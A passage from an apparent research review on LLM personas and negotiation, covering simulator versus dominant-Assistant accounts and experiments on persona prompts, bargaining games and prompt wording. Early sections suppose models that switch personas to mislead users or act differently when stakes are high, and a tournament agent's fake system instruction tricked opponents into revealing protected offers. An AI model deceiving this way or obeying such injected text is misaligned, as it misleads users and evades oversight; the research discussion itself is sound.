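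The router view allows for a simple mechanism, learned in post-training, that picks which persona speaks. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The model would then mislead users even though neither persona lies. A negotiating agent could do the same with its price limit, switching to a persona who doesn't know the limit when the buyer asks about it. If its training rewarded profit, it might also learn to use a stubborn persona when the buyer seems keen and a friendly one when the buyer is about to leave. Researchers would not find this strategy by interviewing each persona, so they would have to look for changes of manner that track the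 agent's profits.

The shoggoth view, named after a monster in horror fiction, holds that the language model has its own goals, possibly alien ones, and wears the Assistant as a mask. Such an agent could bargain honestly through thousands of small deals and behave differently in one that mattered to it, so the bargaining style measured in small deals would poorly predict its behavior when the stakes were highest.

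Marks and colleagues also consider human-like sources of interference. Another persona might be playing the Assistant, or the model might be following the plot of a story in which a helpful Assistant gradually becomes corrupt. If a long negotiation began to resemble such a story, the Assistant could become dishonest late in the negotiation without having planned to.

They don't choose among these views, but they give reasons for expecting personas to explain most of what current assistants do. Pretraining has already taught the model to simulate agents with all sorts of goals, and post-training consists almost entirely of conversations that a human-like character could plausibly have, so the easy way to fit that data is to reuse what the model has already learned. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs. They also point out that Claude Opus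 4.6 behaves much like a base model outside the chat format. When they entered a request for a poem about cats without that format, it continued the text as part of a computer file. An alien agent with stable goals might have shown more sign of them there, although a coin-flip experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text written in other voices.

Marks and colleagues' main reason for doubting their theory is reinforcement learning. It can train networks from random parameters to play superhuman chess without any human characters to imitate, so enough of it might also give a language model goals that belong to no persona. They had not noticed the theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could.

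### A central "I"

Others think reinforcement learning has already given models a central "I". One of them commented on Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research*, a post proposing personas as a way to predict how models generalize. The commenter was probably Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, who makes the same case elsewhere. The commenter argues that a system trained to minimize prediction error will develop a self-model and some form of agency once it can observe the results of its own actions, and that large amounts of reinforcement learning on agentic tasks provide that feedback. On this view, the model can still play arbitrary characters, somewhat as a person can imitate anyone while identifying with one character.

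In *Bridging Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit found that language models resembled the self-modeling agents described by a theory from neuroscience, except that they lacked a tight loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects. In *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* (2026), Kulveit uses John F. Kennedy to explain what the loop changes. A model that plays Kennedy can't phone Jacqueline or sign a check, and it can write in every common programming language, so its experience keeps contradicting the role. A model that plays the Assistant meets users, code interpreters and memory files, just as the role implies. Accurate self-models should therefore win out over inaccurate ones. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as much the same kind of thing as a simulated Kennedy, but Kulveit thinks contact with reality makes the two different.

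Kulveit accepts that developers can still freely set the many traits that experience neither confirms nor contradicts. Bargaining style may or may not be one of them. If a model never haggles during training, a constitution can set its picture of itself as a tough or generous dealer, because no experience tests that picture. But if the model haggles thousands of times and sees which deals close, the results will shape its style regardless of the constitution.

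*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes how that might happen in a model that reasons before it acts. The model drafts several possible answers and selects one, and its persona can influence both steps. A friendly robot asked to make coffee won't think of kicking a baby out of its way, or will reject the idea if it does. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever drafts and selections led to success. In a negotiation scored on profit, training could gradually favor offers that the original character would have rejected, while the agent still sounded as friendly.

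Janus, whose essay inspired much of the simulator account, thinks models differ in how strongly one persona dominates. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, janus sees Claude Opus 3 as tightly bound to one coherent persona and Opus 4 as more of a "hive mind" of many. This is an impression rather than a measurement. If it is right, a developer's commitment to character training does not guarantee a single dominant persona, since both models came from the same company. Researchers would then have to establish how far one persona dominates each model before trusting an average of its bargaining.

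Some experimental evidence suggests that the Assistant has a special position. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters, then asked it, in each character and as the plain Assistant, whether it had written them. When the model played a character far from the Assistant, such as a pirate or a dragon, its answers depended on how much more predictable the text was to that character than to the Assistant. G. then replaced the Assistant in this comparison with each of the other characters. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant ranked among the best three of 23 reference points. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, but it suggests that the model keeps using the Assistant as a standard of comparison while it plays someone else.

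*Many Are My Names* (2026) found a more direct trace by identifying internal features that produce the Assistant's characteristic traits and measuring how often they were active. On average, these features were active in 82% of samples when the model spoke as the Assistant and in 57% when it played other characters. A model told to be a ruthless negotiator may therefore bargain the way the Assistant would play one, which could be much milder than the base model's version.

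### What a dominant persona predicts

If the Assistant persona is dominant, a model with no assigned character should bargain consistently and differently from other models. Its opening demands should cluster around one value across runs and neutral wordings, and it should concede at a similar pace each time. Researchers could train a classifier to identify which model took part in a negotiation. The classifier should see only the offers and acceptances, because with the full text it might recognize a model by its favorite phrases. A high score still wouldn't show that a model bargains consistently, since one that demanded 50 in half its runs and 80 in the rest would be easy to recognize but would fit the simulator account better.

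The account also predicts that a model will return to its usual style after a disturbance. An experimenter can create a disturbance by writing a few uncharacteristic moves into the record as if the model had made them. Under the simulator account, those moves are evidence about the speaker, so the model's next moves depend on how much weight the Assistant had at the start. The table is based on the earlier assumption that a demand of 80 is 18 times more likely from a hard persona than from a fair one, and on the further assumption that the Assistant is fair.

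| Starting weight on the hard persona | After one planted demand | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% | 99.98% |
| 5% | 49% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% | 85% |

A model in the bottom row would recover from one planted demand but not from three. Bigelow and colleagues found that real models update more slowly than this, so the actual thresholds are probably higher. The number of planted demands a model can recover from therefore measures how dominant its persona is. If it still returned to its usual demands after dozens, a fixed central character would describe it better than a mixture that updates on every move.

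The follow-up test by Maiya and colleagues is a one-move version of this experiment, and it shows that more thorough training makes recovery more reliable. In a bargaining version, the experimenter should plant bare numbers or imitate the model's phrasing, because the model might discount planted moves that don't sound like its own. In G.'s study, the plain Assistant claimed authorship of its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, but of a pirate's with a probability of only 0.05.

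The most demanding prediction is that training on character alone will change bargaining in games that never appeared in the training data. Testing this requires a constitution that doesn't mention prices, offers or games. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* instead trains models on bargaining itself, using example negotiations and then reinforcement learning. That kind of training can't test the prediction, because a model could improve at haggling this way whether or not it had a character.

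Maiya and colleagues have released the models they trained, so a first test would take few resources. Researchers could predict the direction of each change, then run the ultimatum game, the Nash demand game and a price negotiation on each model before and after character training. The remorseful persona, which is timid and constantly seeks reassurance, should open with modest demands and concede quickly. The sycophantic one should accept nearly anything, and the impulsive one should settle in fewer turns. To measure how much fine-tuning alone changes how models play, researchers could also test models trained for just as long on text with no particular character. If the remorseful model apologized throughout but held out for the same price as before, character training would have changed how it talks without changing how it bargains.

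## Experiments that tell a model which character to play

Most experiments on character and bargaining use persona prompts, because adding a sentence to a prompt is easier than training a character into a model. These experiments show how much a model's bargaining can change when it is told to play a character. It is harder to tell whether the same kind of change explains its behavior when nobody has assigned it one.

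### Ruthless sellers and generous ones

In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) had six models haggle over an item that cost the seller 40 units of play money and was worth up to 60 to the buyer. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each player received one of six personas or, in a control condition, none, and each pair had ten turns to agree. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer won if it was below 50. The table summarizes 1,737 rounds.

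| Persona | Wins as seller | Average price as seller | Wins as buyer | Average price as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 56.0 | 63% | 46.4 |
| Cunning | 64% | 55.1 | 62% | 47.0 |
| Selfish | 51% | 51.6 | 55% | 49.0 |
| Desperate | 44% | 47.5 | 61% | 46.7 |
| None (control) | 33% | 47.5 | 48% | 51.0 |
| Cooperative | 16% | 43.9 | 42% | 52.4 |
| Altruistic | 15% | 43.6 | 44% | 52.3 |

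These are large differences for a surplus of 20. At the average prices, a competitive seller took about 80% of the surplus and an altruistic one took 18%. In both roles, players without a persona were closer to the altruistic players than to the competitive ones, which fits the idea that an accommodating Assistant underlies the personas. But the choice of model mattered at least as much as the persona. Across all personas, the average selling price ranged from 40.1 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 55.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

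The personas also came with bargaining instructions. The competitive buyer's prompt said to "push aggressively" and spend as little as possible, so a low price shows that the model followed the prompt. The desperate persona was described as "a calculated performer who exaggerates neediness". In one example from Jeon and colleagues, a seller with this persona plans in its private reasoning to open at 80 and "act desperate". Near the end, it tells the buyer it is on its knees over the last 2 units. This reads like someone putting on an act, as the prompt had asked.

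In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) mostly gave their agents life stories instead of bargaining instructions. The 20 personas included a forgiving psychology student, a mechanic who had been cheated in business and a Lisbon car salesman living on commission. The game was a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, in which Split means cooperate and Steal means defect. Four small open-weight models played it in European Portuguese against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no assigned persona. Each model played one 15-round session with each persona at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 160 sessions.

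Both players chose Split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. The models Phi-4 and Ministral 3 3B chose Split in every round of most sessions, whether they played the forgiving student or the car salesman. Two Gemma models varied more and sometimes retaliated after a betrayal. The personas that Leon and colleagues classed as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently. The two they classed as analytical, a detached rationalist and a risk-taker, exploited their partner most.

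The experiment ran only one session per combination, so it can't separate the effect of a persona from ordinary variation across runs. GPT-4.1 mini also had no fixed rule of play, so it may have caused some of the cooperation. Still, a life story seems to change a model's behavior less than an order to push aggressively does. Leon and colleagues conclude that the effect of a persona depends on the model and that strong default behavior limits how well they could isolate it.

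### Turning a trait up by degrees

A persona prompt usually offers a few crude settings, such as generous or ruthless. Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, tried to vary a trait continuously. They wrote one prompt describing a person very high in a trait and another describing a person very low in it, then combined the model's predictions under the two prompts at every token. If A(t) and B(t) are the predictions for token t under the high and low prompts, the combined score is:

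A(t) + λ[A(t) − B(t)]

A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. At λ = 0 the model follows the high prompt, and at λ = −1 it follows the low one.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on the dictator game, in which one player divides $100 with a coworker who has no say. They don't name the model they used. The amount given away had a correlation of 0.74 with the strength of honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. The correlation was 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality. Studies of people have found the same order, with honesty-humility mattering most and emotionality hardly at all.

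The match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers set λ to values from −30 to 30 in steps of 10, and only λ = 0 lies in the range between the two prompts. The other six settings exaggerate the difference between the prompts, so the experiment mostly measured the generosity of people more honest or more greedy than either description. The correlations also depend on this choice. Real people cluster around the middle of a trait, so any correlation with their behavior is smaller.

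Yeh and colleagues also tried a plain weighted average, λA(t) + (1 − λ)B(t), which is the simulator account's mixture formula for two characters. Scores on a personality questionnaire tended to jump between extremes as the weight changed, so they preferred the other method. A model that averages two confident predictions will give one answer or the other, as in the earlier example, where the model demanded 50 or 80 but never 65.

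### The same traits in people and in models

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Exploring Big Five Personality and AI Capability Effects in LLM-Simulated Negotiation Dialogues* (Cohen, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports 8,686 conversations in which GPT-4o mini agents with assigned levels of these traits haggled over second-hand goods. Agreeableness and extraversion had the most influence. They significantly affected ratings of how believable an agent was, how well it met its goals and how much it learned, but no trait significantly affected ratings of its financial gain. Traits most consistently affected the believability rating, which partly measures how well an agent fits its assigned profile.

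Cohen and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate 1,280 job negotiations between a candidate and an AI recruiter. The candidate's agreeableness and extraversion changed the wording of the conversation much more than the recruiter's assigned transparency, competence or adaptability did. Cohen and colleagues show the sizes of these effects in charts. They judged the results realistic because the results matched earlier research on personality, but they did not have people negotiate in the same scenarios.

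*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using 248 dialogues from an existing collection in which two people act out a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer bought it online for a terminally ill nephew and believes the seller misdescribed it. Each has posted a hostile review of the other. They must settle whether the seller gives a refund and whether each removes their review and apologizes. Each player is scored from 0 to 100 on how much they got of what they wanted, with each issue weighted by its importance to them.

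Kwon and colleagues had pairs of agents argue the same case. They drew the agents' Big Five profiles from the distribution in the human data and expressed each profile as 15 adjectives, adding "very" or "a bit" to strengthen or weaken them. They used regression to estimate how much a player's score changed with each of that player's traits, holding constant the other player's traits and the role of buyer or seller. Kwon and colleagues call one of their models GPT-4, but it was GPT-4o mini.

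| Players | Dialogues | Change in score per step of agreeableness | Seller's score minus buyer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 248 | +0.7 (not significant) | −6.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 500 | −4.4 | +33.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 250 | −2.5 | −24.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 250 | −4.5 | −10.6 |

None of the five traits significantly predicted people's scores. In all three models, more agreeable agents did worse. GPT-4o mini also did better when extraverted, and Gemini when conscientious or open. In a separate analysis by role, Kwon and colleagues report that a one-step increase in agreeableness lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 2.6 points as a buyer and 3.3 as a seller. The seller figure seems to be an error. The regression's interaction term implies a loss of about 6.0 points for sellers, which also fits better with the average of 4.4 across both roles.

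This looks like caricature, which exaggerates one feature of a person and leaves out most of the rest. An agreeable person in a dispute may also be stubborn about money, experienced with refunds or in a bad mood that day, whereas an agreeable agent has a list of adjectives that stays in its prompt throughout the conversation. Two agents built on the same model differ only in those adjectives and in how important they consider each issue, so the adjectives influence an agent more than a trait influences a person. The text that models learn from may add to the effect, since a writer who introduces a character as "very agreeable" usually intends the trait to matter to the plot.

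The models also did not reproduce the effects that personality did have on people. More neurotic people were less likely to be the one who accepted the final offer, and their partners were more likely to accept. Claude's acceptances depended on extraversion instead, and GPT-4o mini's and Gemini's were not significantly linked to any trait.

The word "caricature" may be too strong, however. The human estimate for agreeableness isn't significant, but there may still be a real effect. Its p-value of 0.68 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −2.6 to +4.0. That interval excludes losses as large as GPT-4o mini's and Gemini's but just includes Claude's. A step of agreeableness may also mean different things in the two groups, because people's traits came from a questionnaire and the agents' from a six-level setting. Questionnaires measure personality with some error, which makes personality's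 effects look smaller, while the experimenters knew each agent's assigned traits exactly.

The agreeable agents also had different incentives. Agreeable people in the human data cared more about apologies, so Kwon and colleagues gave apologies more weight for agreeable agents. The score uses the same weights, so part of the effect on scores may come from the payoffs rather than from softer bargaining.

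The models did not exaggerate the effect of extraversion on competitive tactics, meaning threats and appeals to rules or rights. Among people, the share of such tactics rose by 1.7 percentage points per step of extraversion, compared with 1.0 for GPT-4o mini, 1.1 for Gemini and no significant change for Claude. The models exaggerated most clearly in how much agreeable agents gave away.

Kwon and colleagues describe the models as "more polarized and rigid" than people. People established the facts first and moved on to proposals and concessions later, while the models mostly made proposals from the start and changed tactics little. This may be partly because the models were instructed to propose a trade-off with at least one concession whenever they rejected an offer.

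Perhaps the most useful result for the dispute between the two accounts is that each model responded to calm messages in a similar way across the assigned personalities. GPT-4o mini readily answered them with competitive ones, while Claude hardly ever did and usually calmed things down. Sellers far outscored buyers when GPT-4o mini played both sides, but buyers far outscored sellers when Claude did, so an agent's score depended on its model and role as well as on its 15 adjectives.

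### Warmth, dominance and steadiness

The largest experiment with prompted negotiators was a tournament reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. The resulting 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a table or chair. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and advocacy for one's own interests).

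Warm agents reached more deals than cold agents and earned more points on average when failed negotiations were counted. In the rental and job negotiations, they earned fewer points per deal than cold agents but made up for it by failing less often. For example, an agent that reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and earns 50 points per deal averages 45 points, while one that reaches a deal in 70% and earns 60 points per deal averages 42. Dominant agents won better terms in the deals they made but lost some of that advantage to failed negotiations.

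MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the study, describes two of the agents. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents routinely walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

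This seems to contradict Jeon and colleagues, whose competitive personas won most often. In both studies, tough agents got better prices when they reached a deal, but toughness carried little risk in Jeon's game, where only 4% of rounds with a competitive seller ended without a winner. In the tournament, walking away was common enough to hurt ruthless agents' results.

The tournament is weaker evidence about warmth than its 180,098 negotiations suggest, because the comparison between warm and cold prompts is based on 451 prompts. The organizers also did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written prompts that were better in other ways.

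Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose a more controlled approach in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*. Researchers would set an agent's warmth and dominance to chosen levels, such as 50 out of 100 on each, and vary them in small steps to see which combination works best for each goal. The two dimensions come from the interpersonal circumplex, a model in personality psychology that treats them as independent. People find it hard to be very warm and very dominant at once, even when asked to, but Vaccaro and Curhan expect agents to do it reliably.

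Vaccaro and Curhan also claim that agents hold an assigned persona more steadily than people do. A person told to stay warm may turn cold when tired or when the other side is hostile. They argue that an agent has no such emotions or fatigue to disturb it. An agent can also start each negotiation unaffected by the last one, unless its software gives it a memory.

Their article is a proposal and doesn't test agents and people side by side. The unchanging tactics in Kwon and colleagues' disputes partly support the claim, but the survey-and-conversation study described earlier found that agents drifted toward agreement whatever their profile. The tournament also produced a counterexample in an agent called "Inject+Voss". It sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their opening, middle and final offers and promising to keep the answers hidden. Opponents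 complied and revealed what their designers had told them to protect. An agent may therefore be less upset by an insult than a person would be, but still abandon its role in response to a well-worded message from the other side.

Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge that warmth or dominance in an agent's behavior need not reflect the kind of stable disposition a human negotiator has. They add that a step from 60 to 70 in warmth may not equal a step from 70 to 80, and that results may differ between models. Kwon and colleagues did not test other phrasings of their personality prompts, though even the format of a persona description can change how a model plays.

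### Why obedience and simulation look alike

These experiments show that models have a wide repertoire and usually follow instructions about how to bargain. Exceptions include Phi-4, which cooperated steadily, and Project Deal, a market where agents traded real goods and where telling them to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. The simulator account predicts such a repertoire, but so does the dominant-persona account, because the Assistant's best-trained habit is doing what people ask.

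Suppose a model demands 80 in 90% of runs after a prompt tells it to be ruthless. The mixture formula can explain this in two ways. The prompt may have put 90% of the weight on a hard dealer who always demands 80, or the Assistant may still have all the weight and follow the instruction 90% of the time. This kind of experiment can't show which explanation is right.

A model that keeps some of its usual manner in an assigned role gives some evidence for a persistent Assistant. Claude, for example, tends to calm disputes whatever adjectives it is given. A defender of the simulator account could reply that the adjectives were too weak to outweigh the training behind Claude's usual character.

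A better test would ask for one trait and measure others. An experimenter could tell a model playing a seller only to open high, then count how often it invents rival offers or insults the buyer. A model that has switched to the character of a ruthless dealer should do more of both, whereas an obedient Assistant should open high and otherwise behave as before. Most of the persona prompts in these studies can't provide this test because they specify all these traits together. Jeon and colleagues' cunning persona, for example, was defined as both exploitative and deceptive.

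Even if persona prompts do replace one character with another, that wouldn't show that a model switches characters when nobody tells it to. Jeon and colleagues' control results are consistent with such switching but don't establish it. Sellers without a persona had an average price of 47.5 and won 33% of the time. If they had behaved like the competitive character in 32% of rounds and like the altruistic one in the rest, their average price would have been 47.6 and they would have won 31% of the time. But the control figures combine six models whose average selling prices differed by up to 15 units, playing against opponents with seven different sets of instructions, so six perfectly consistent bargainers could have produced the same averages. To detect switching, an experimenter would need many runs of a single model, with no assigned character, against an opponent that always plays the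 same way.

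## Experiments that reword the game or follow one agent over many rounds

Under both accounts, a model should play much the same way as long as its character stays the same. Researchers can test this by changing only the layout of a prompt or by following one agent over many rounds. Some of the largest swings in cooperation appear in these experiments, and neither account explains them easily.

### One persona written three ways

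Ye and colleagues had two copies of a model play a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and told them it would last ten rounds. Both copies received the same persona, a strategic player out to maximize its own payoff. The persona was written as two sentences of prose, four bullet points or a table with four rows. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose and in 23.0% with the bullet points. Each version had 30 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 62 to 88 percentage points. The accompanying table shows how much each change of format altered the cooperation rate, in percentage points.

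| Model | Prose to bullet points | Prose to table | Bullet points to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 (not significant) | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 (not significant) |

The three versions, which Ye and colleagues print in full, describe nearly the same character. Each tells the agent to maximize its long-term payoff, look for weaknesses in the opponent's play and adapt its strategy. But the prose version mentions competition only in passing ("while staying competitive"), whereas the bulleted version makes it a separate instruction ("Stay strategic and competitive"). A model could reasonably read the bulleted version as describing a slightly more combative character, but that difference hardly justifies cooperating only a quarter as often.

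The bullet points and the table make a cleaner comparison because they contain the same four instructions, word for word. The table only adds a label to each row, such as "Goal" or "Style". Cooperation was 74 points higher with the table than with the bullet points for GPT-5.2, and 63 points higher for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation fell by about 36 points with either format, so the shared wording may have caused the drop rather than the layout.

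A defender of the simulator account could say that writing about cutthroat competition uses bulleted goals more often than tables of goals, but nobody predicted this. The dominant-persona account has a similar problem, since a steady Assistant should interpret instructions the same way in a list as in a table.

The prose result is odd too. If GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of all rounds, at least 82% of the agents must have cooperated in the last one, even though they had instructions to exploit their opponents, had nothing to gain by cooperating, and could exploit them most safely in that round.

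Ye and colleagues also kept the prose persona and reworded the game. One version used standard terms, another offered a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person, and a third described the moves as safer or riskier. For three of the four models, this wording mattered less than the use of bullet points, although it seems to reveal more about a player's character. The largest difference between two framings was 19.3 points for GPT-5.2, 9.0 for Gemini (not significant), 8.8 for DeepSeek and 3.3 for Claude Haiku.

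GPT-5.2 cooperated 19.3 points more often under the moral wording than under the standard one, so its rate under the standard wording can't have been above 80.7%. Yet with the same prose persona, it cooperated in 98.2% of rounds in the layout experiment, which used slightly different game instructions. This looks like another wording effect, though an unplanned one. By contrast, changing how the prompt presented the earlier rounds, for instance as a table or as a narrative, altered GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points.

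The same researchers had already described the persona effect that May in a position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They reported gaps of 76, 77, 36 and 1 points between prose and bullet points for the same four models. The two papers count as a single piece of evidence because the settings were the same and the researchers describe the October paper as an extension of the earlier one.

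### Why playing against a copy can magnify a difference

In another part of the experiment, each model played against four simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that plays at random and one that copies the model's last move. The switch from prose to bullet points changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs, compared with 75 points against a copy of itself. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude Haiku (by 46 points) and Gemini (by 29), but smaller for DeepSeek (by 9).

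For example, suppose an agent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game, and one version of the prompt makes it defect at random in 10% of the rounds in which it would otherwise cooperate. Against a program that always cooperates, this agent will cooperate 90% of the time. Against a copy of itself, any stray defection soon leads both players to defect for the rest of the game, and over ten rounds each cooperates only about 45% of the time. A prompt that caused no stray defections would produce full cooperation in both settings, so the difference between the two prompts is 10 percentage points against the program and about 55 against a copy.

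Feedback between the players is probably not the whole explanation. One of the four programs always defects, and a model that retaliates will soon defect against it however its persona is laid out, which lowers the average effect of layout against programs. The prompts also differed, describing a program as an opponent with a fixed policy and a copy as "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing".

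GPT-5.2's play with the table shows that this description of the opponent matters. In their May paper, Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose when it faced the program that always cooperates. Defecting against that program earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so 2 is the largest possible difference. With the table, GPT-5.2 must therefore have defected in practically every round, including the first. Against a copy of itself, it cooperated in 97% of rounds with the same table, so it must have cooperated in the first round at least 70% of the time. The players had no history to react to in that round, so the description of the opponent is the most likely cause of the difference.

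This makes sense for a strategic character, because a fixed program may be easy to exploit, while another model can retaliate. With the table, GPT-5.2 largely followed its persona instructions. With the prose, it cooperated even with a program it could have exploited freely, and with the bullet points, it mostly defected against a partner that might have cooperated.

### Agents that switch every round

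The simulator account predicts that an agent's moves within a run will resemble each other, but a study of small models found almost the reverse. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play four games for ten rounds without telling them when the game would end. Each game offered two moves, A and B, under one of six framings, such as business rivals or close friends. In half of the 19,200 games, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each move. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending them doesn't change the payoffs or commit anyone to a move.

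Lorè and colleagues measured how often an agent changed its move from one round to the next. If aₜ is the move in round t and T is the number of rounds, the switching rate is:

S = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ₌₂ᵀ 1[aₜ ≠ aₜ₋₁]

The bracketed term is 1 if the two moves differ and 0 otherwise. An agent that always plays A has S = 0, and one that alternates every round has S = 1.

An agent that plays A with the same probability p in every round, regardless of what came before, can't have an average S above one half. It can switch by playing A and then B or B and then A, each with probability p(1 − p). Its expected switching rate is therefore 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/2 when p = 1/2. A single game can exceed that by luck, but an agent tossing a fair coin would switch at all nine opportunities in only one game out of 512 on average.

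Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen's 4,800 agents switched at all nine opportunities, as did 83.2% of Granite's. Across all models and games, the switching rate fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them. These two models accounted for most of the fall.

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Switching in Harmony without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.4% | 11.3% | 99.8% |
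| Granite 3.3 8B | 91.7% | 18.2% | 92.7% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37.0% | 28.6% | 27.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0% | 17.5% | 13.4% |

The last column, for the game called Harmony, is the most puzzling. A is always the better move in this game because it earns 5 instead of 1 if the other player chooses A, and 3 instead of 0 if the other player chooses B. Two agents that always played A would each earn 5 points per round. Qwen's agents averaged 2.37 because most pairs switched together between A and B, and they earned nothing when both played B.

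Qwen's switching rate of 99.8% in Harmony contradicts the predicted consistency within a run, under which moves from the same run should be positively correlated or, at worst, uncorrelated. Lorè and colleagues show that the switching rate is S = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), where p is the probability of playing A and ρ is the correlation between one move and the next. Qwen played A in about half of its Harmony rounds, so its switching rate implies a correlation of almost −1. The dominant-persona account doesn't explain the switching either, because a steady Assistant trying to score points would keep choosing A.

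In Snowdrift, another of the games, 88% of the Qwen pairs that alternated perfectly did so in step, earning 3 points each and then 0. This doesn't fit agents playing a character who takes turns, since such players would alternate out of step. Taking turns would make some sense in Snowdrift, because each player would earn 5 and 1 in turn, which averages the same 3 points as if both always played A. A character who returns favors by copying the other player's last move can't explain the pattern either, since two copiers who open with the same move never change it.

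Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may simply avoid repeating the letter they produced last. They can't confirm this because they always called the moves A and B, listed them in that order and presented earlier rounds in the same way. They also left the software's repetition penalty, a setting that discourages recently used words, at its default.

Messages reduced switching significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and increased it in five, all of which involved friends or colleagues. They also made the agents more cooperative. Qwen cooperated in 44% of prisoner's dilemma rounds without messages and in 91% with them. A natural explanation under the simulator account is that when an agent writes a friendly sentence, it gives itself evidence that it is friendly.

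Lorè and colleagues tested how messages work by replacing only the latest message in recorded games and measuring how likely the model's successive moves were to differ. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered this probability by 12.9 points compared with no message. Irrelevant text beginning "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7.4 points, but the same text raised it by 8.2 when the prompt attributed it to the partner. So Qwen responded to both the content of a message and its apparent source. For Falcon, the unattributed sky text lowered the probability about as much as a real message did. For Granite, it lowered the probability more than a real message, which had no clear effect.

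These results suggest that some of the steadying comes from extra text in the prompt and has little to do with character. But the recorded games all came from the condition with messages, where most agents had already settled on one move, so the test can't show how messages stopped the alternation.

The models did take some account of what messages meant. Lorè and colleagues compared a message promising to seek mutual benefit with one announcing a selfish aim. Compared with the cooperative message, the selfish one made Gemma 11.9 points more likely to switch if its partner had just played A, but 24.3 points less likely if its partner had just played B.

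A further experiment altered the models' activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. Lorè and colleagues averaged the activations that followed the cooperative message, did the same for the selfish message, and took the difference as a direction d. While the model chose each move in new prisoner's dilemma games with messages, they removed that direction from its activations h:

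h′ = h − (h · d)d

They ran 60 pairs of games for each layer they tested in Qwen and Falcon, which both have 28 layers. Removing the direction at layer 22 raised Qwen's switching rate from 6% to 70%, and removing it at layer 20 raised Falcon's by 58 percentage points. Removing it at layer 18 or earlier didn't increase switching in either model. After the change at layer 22, Qwen's average uncertainty was about what it would be if it gave one move 97% probability, so it was alternating confidently and not choosing at random.

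The experiment doesn't show that this direction represents a cooperative character. The cooperative and selfish messages also favor different moves, so the direction may represent little more than "play A". Lorè and colleagues also didn't remove random directions in these full games, so removing an unrelated direction might have had a similar effect.

The alternation may also be limited to small models, since all four had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 can't have alternated much in Ye and colleagues' prose condition, because it cooperated 98.2% of the time and so had a switching rate of at most about 4%.

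### Adding numbers to a story

Larger models are also sensitive to how researchers present a game. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios written with GPT-5.1, each built on one of six simple games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defense minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The same model decided for both sides, without communication between them. Cobben and colleagues counted how often the pair of choices gave the highest total payoff and how often it was an equilibrium.

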